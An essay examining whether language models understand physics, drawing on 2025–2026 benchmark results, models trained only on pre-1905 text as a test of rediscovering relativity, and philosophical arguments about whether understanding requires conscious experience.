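Language models' results on physics tests have changed quickly. In February 2025, in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues tested models on 57 new problems, from undergraduate to research level, and judged the best of the models "still of limited use for researchers". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 90.4 per cent on the 602 test problems of *Physics* (2025), a university-level collection. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 88.5 per cent.

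*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 research problems from specialists rather than on textbook questions. The answers had to be checkable, hard to guess and unpublished. A leading expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem. Each model ran as an agent that could write and run its own programs, with or without access to the web.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
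|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra solved all six problems on gravitation and cosmology. Several of its answers seemed wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. With web search, it missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved that problem either. Each agent took the test only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

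One of the problems concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, so the solver has to adapt its equations and then work out the answer numerically. With web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas without making the necessary changes. GPT-4 made similar errors on rare ciphers, where it solved the familiar version of a task instead of the actual one. Astra made the changes and got the right answer. Hills requires this kind of ability with similar cases, though this problem is much harder than turning a light clock on its side.

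The agents did almost as well without web search, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. Memorising formulas doesn't count against the models' understanding, since physicists do it too, and nobody could have memorised the answers to these problems. But the researchers marked only the final numbers, so a high score is strong evidence that a model can derive new results from known ones, but weaker evidence that it could explain the physics or recognise which steps matter.

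The problems also leave out much of what physicists do. Chandra and colleagues chose calculations that extend known results by known techniques, and point out that a theorist must first construct theories and decide which questions to ask. In their experience, agents are poor at dropping a problem that turns out to be too hard and finding an easier one that is equally interesting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on most of the "Discover" tasks in *PHYRD* (2026), but only two points out of six on one in high-energy physics.

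All these systems are post-trained, and Astra and its rivals also had programs to do their calculations, so their scores don't show how much of their performance comes from next-word prediction.

### Models from before Einstein

A model trained on thousands of explanations of relativity might always be adapting one of them when it writes about the theory, so some developers have trained models only on old text. Michael Hla's *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers published before 1905. According to its documentation, it has information about Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but none about special relativity.

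A model trained only on text from before 1905 can't be expected to continue "The theory of special relativity is" sensibly, because the phrase didn't exist. Next-word prediction also wouldn't reward it for reaching the theory without the phrase. The best predictor of text from 1904 would continue "light waves travel through" with "the ether", the invisible medium that special relativity made unnecessary. The physicist Joseph Larmor had already applied the time-dilation factor to orbiting electrons in *Aether and Matter* (1900). Einstein's contribution was to derive it from two postulates that apply to every clock. A system could predict the same numbers without moving to the deeper theory, just as Kepler's ellipses can predict a planet's path without Newton's force.

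Hla therefore added post-training. He rewarded a related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. It scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later version did better. The description of v6 names the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay. These observations led physicists towards quantum theory, so v6's score is not evidence that it came anywhere near relativity.

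Two problems can make success in any such experiment misleading. Old collections can contain later text by mistake, and Hla notes in the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard version of his base model was trained on some data from after 1900. The person who designs the rewards also knows the answer and can unintentionally lead the model towards it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the models are tiny by current standards. *GPT-1905* had less than a three-hundredth of the training text of Llama 3.1 405B, so its failure would be weak evidence about what a large model could do.

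Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of this experiment as a test for artificial general intelligence. He would train a system only on knowledge from before the end of 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports. The training text would include special relativity and Einstein's first ideas about gravity and acceleration. The makers of talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, raise the same question in a report that Willison quotes on his blog. Their model can't be used for this test because its 260 billion tokens of training text run to the end of 1930, as *Introducing talkie* explains.

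If a system passed without help, it would be very hard to say that it was just repeating what people had written. But failing would not show a lack of understanding, because nearly all the physicists who understood special relativity in 1911 failed to discover the general theory.

### Whether understanding requires experience

Some philosophers would deny that a system understands relativity even if it passed Hassabis's test, because they think understanding requires conscious experience. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) compares Jack, who speaks only English, with Jacques, who speaks only French, as both listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but only Jacques has the experience of understanding them. Searle argued in the 1990s that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A similar thought makes his Chinese room argument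 more persuasive, since the man in the room would notice that the symbols meant nothing to him.

On the other hand, a physicist in dreamless sleep still understands relativity, which suggests that understanding is closer to an ability than to an experience, as Wittgenstein thought. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked.

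Searle could reply that the sleeping physicist still understands relativity because she would think about it consciously if she woke up. The experiment with zips shows only that people can feel sure without understanding. This is compatible with Strawson's view, which requires only that some experience be necessary for understanding. That claim is harder to test because every creature we are confident understands anything is also conscious.

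People often combine this question with whether intelligence requires a body. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes defenders of AI who argue that we would credit a disembodied alien on the radio with intelligence, and who point out that Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A critic there thinks it unfair of them to call the demand for a body anthropocentric. Hawking is also a poor test of whether experience matters, since he had plenty of it. The alien is a better test, but anyone who imagines it probably imagines it as conscious.

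Two systems that give every token the same probability have the same surprisal, whether or not either experiences anything, so training can select for experience only if it improves predictions. If experience is part of understanding, a system needs understanding to continue the phrase well only if no unconscious system could produce the same probabilities. Block's lookup table is a conceivable counterexample unless it is conscious, and nobody has shown that every smaller system producing those probabilities would have to be conscious.
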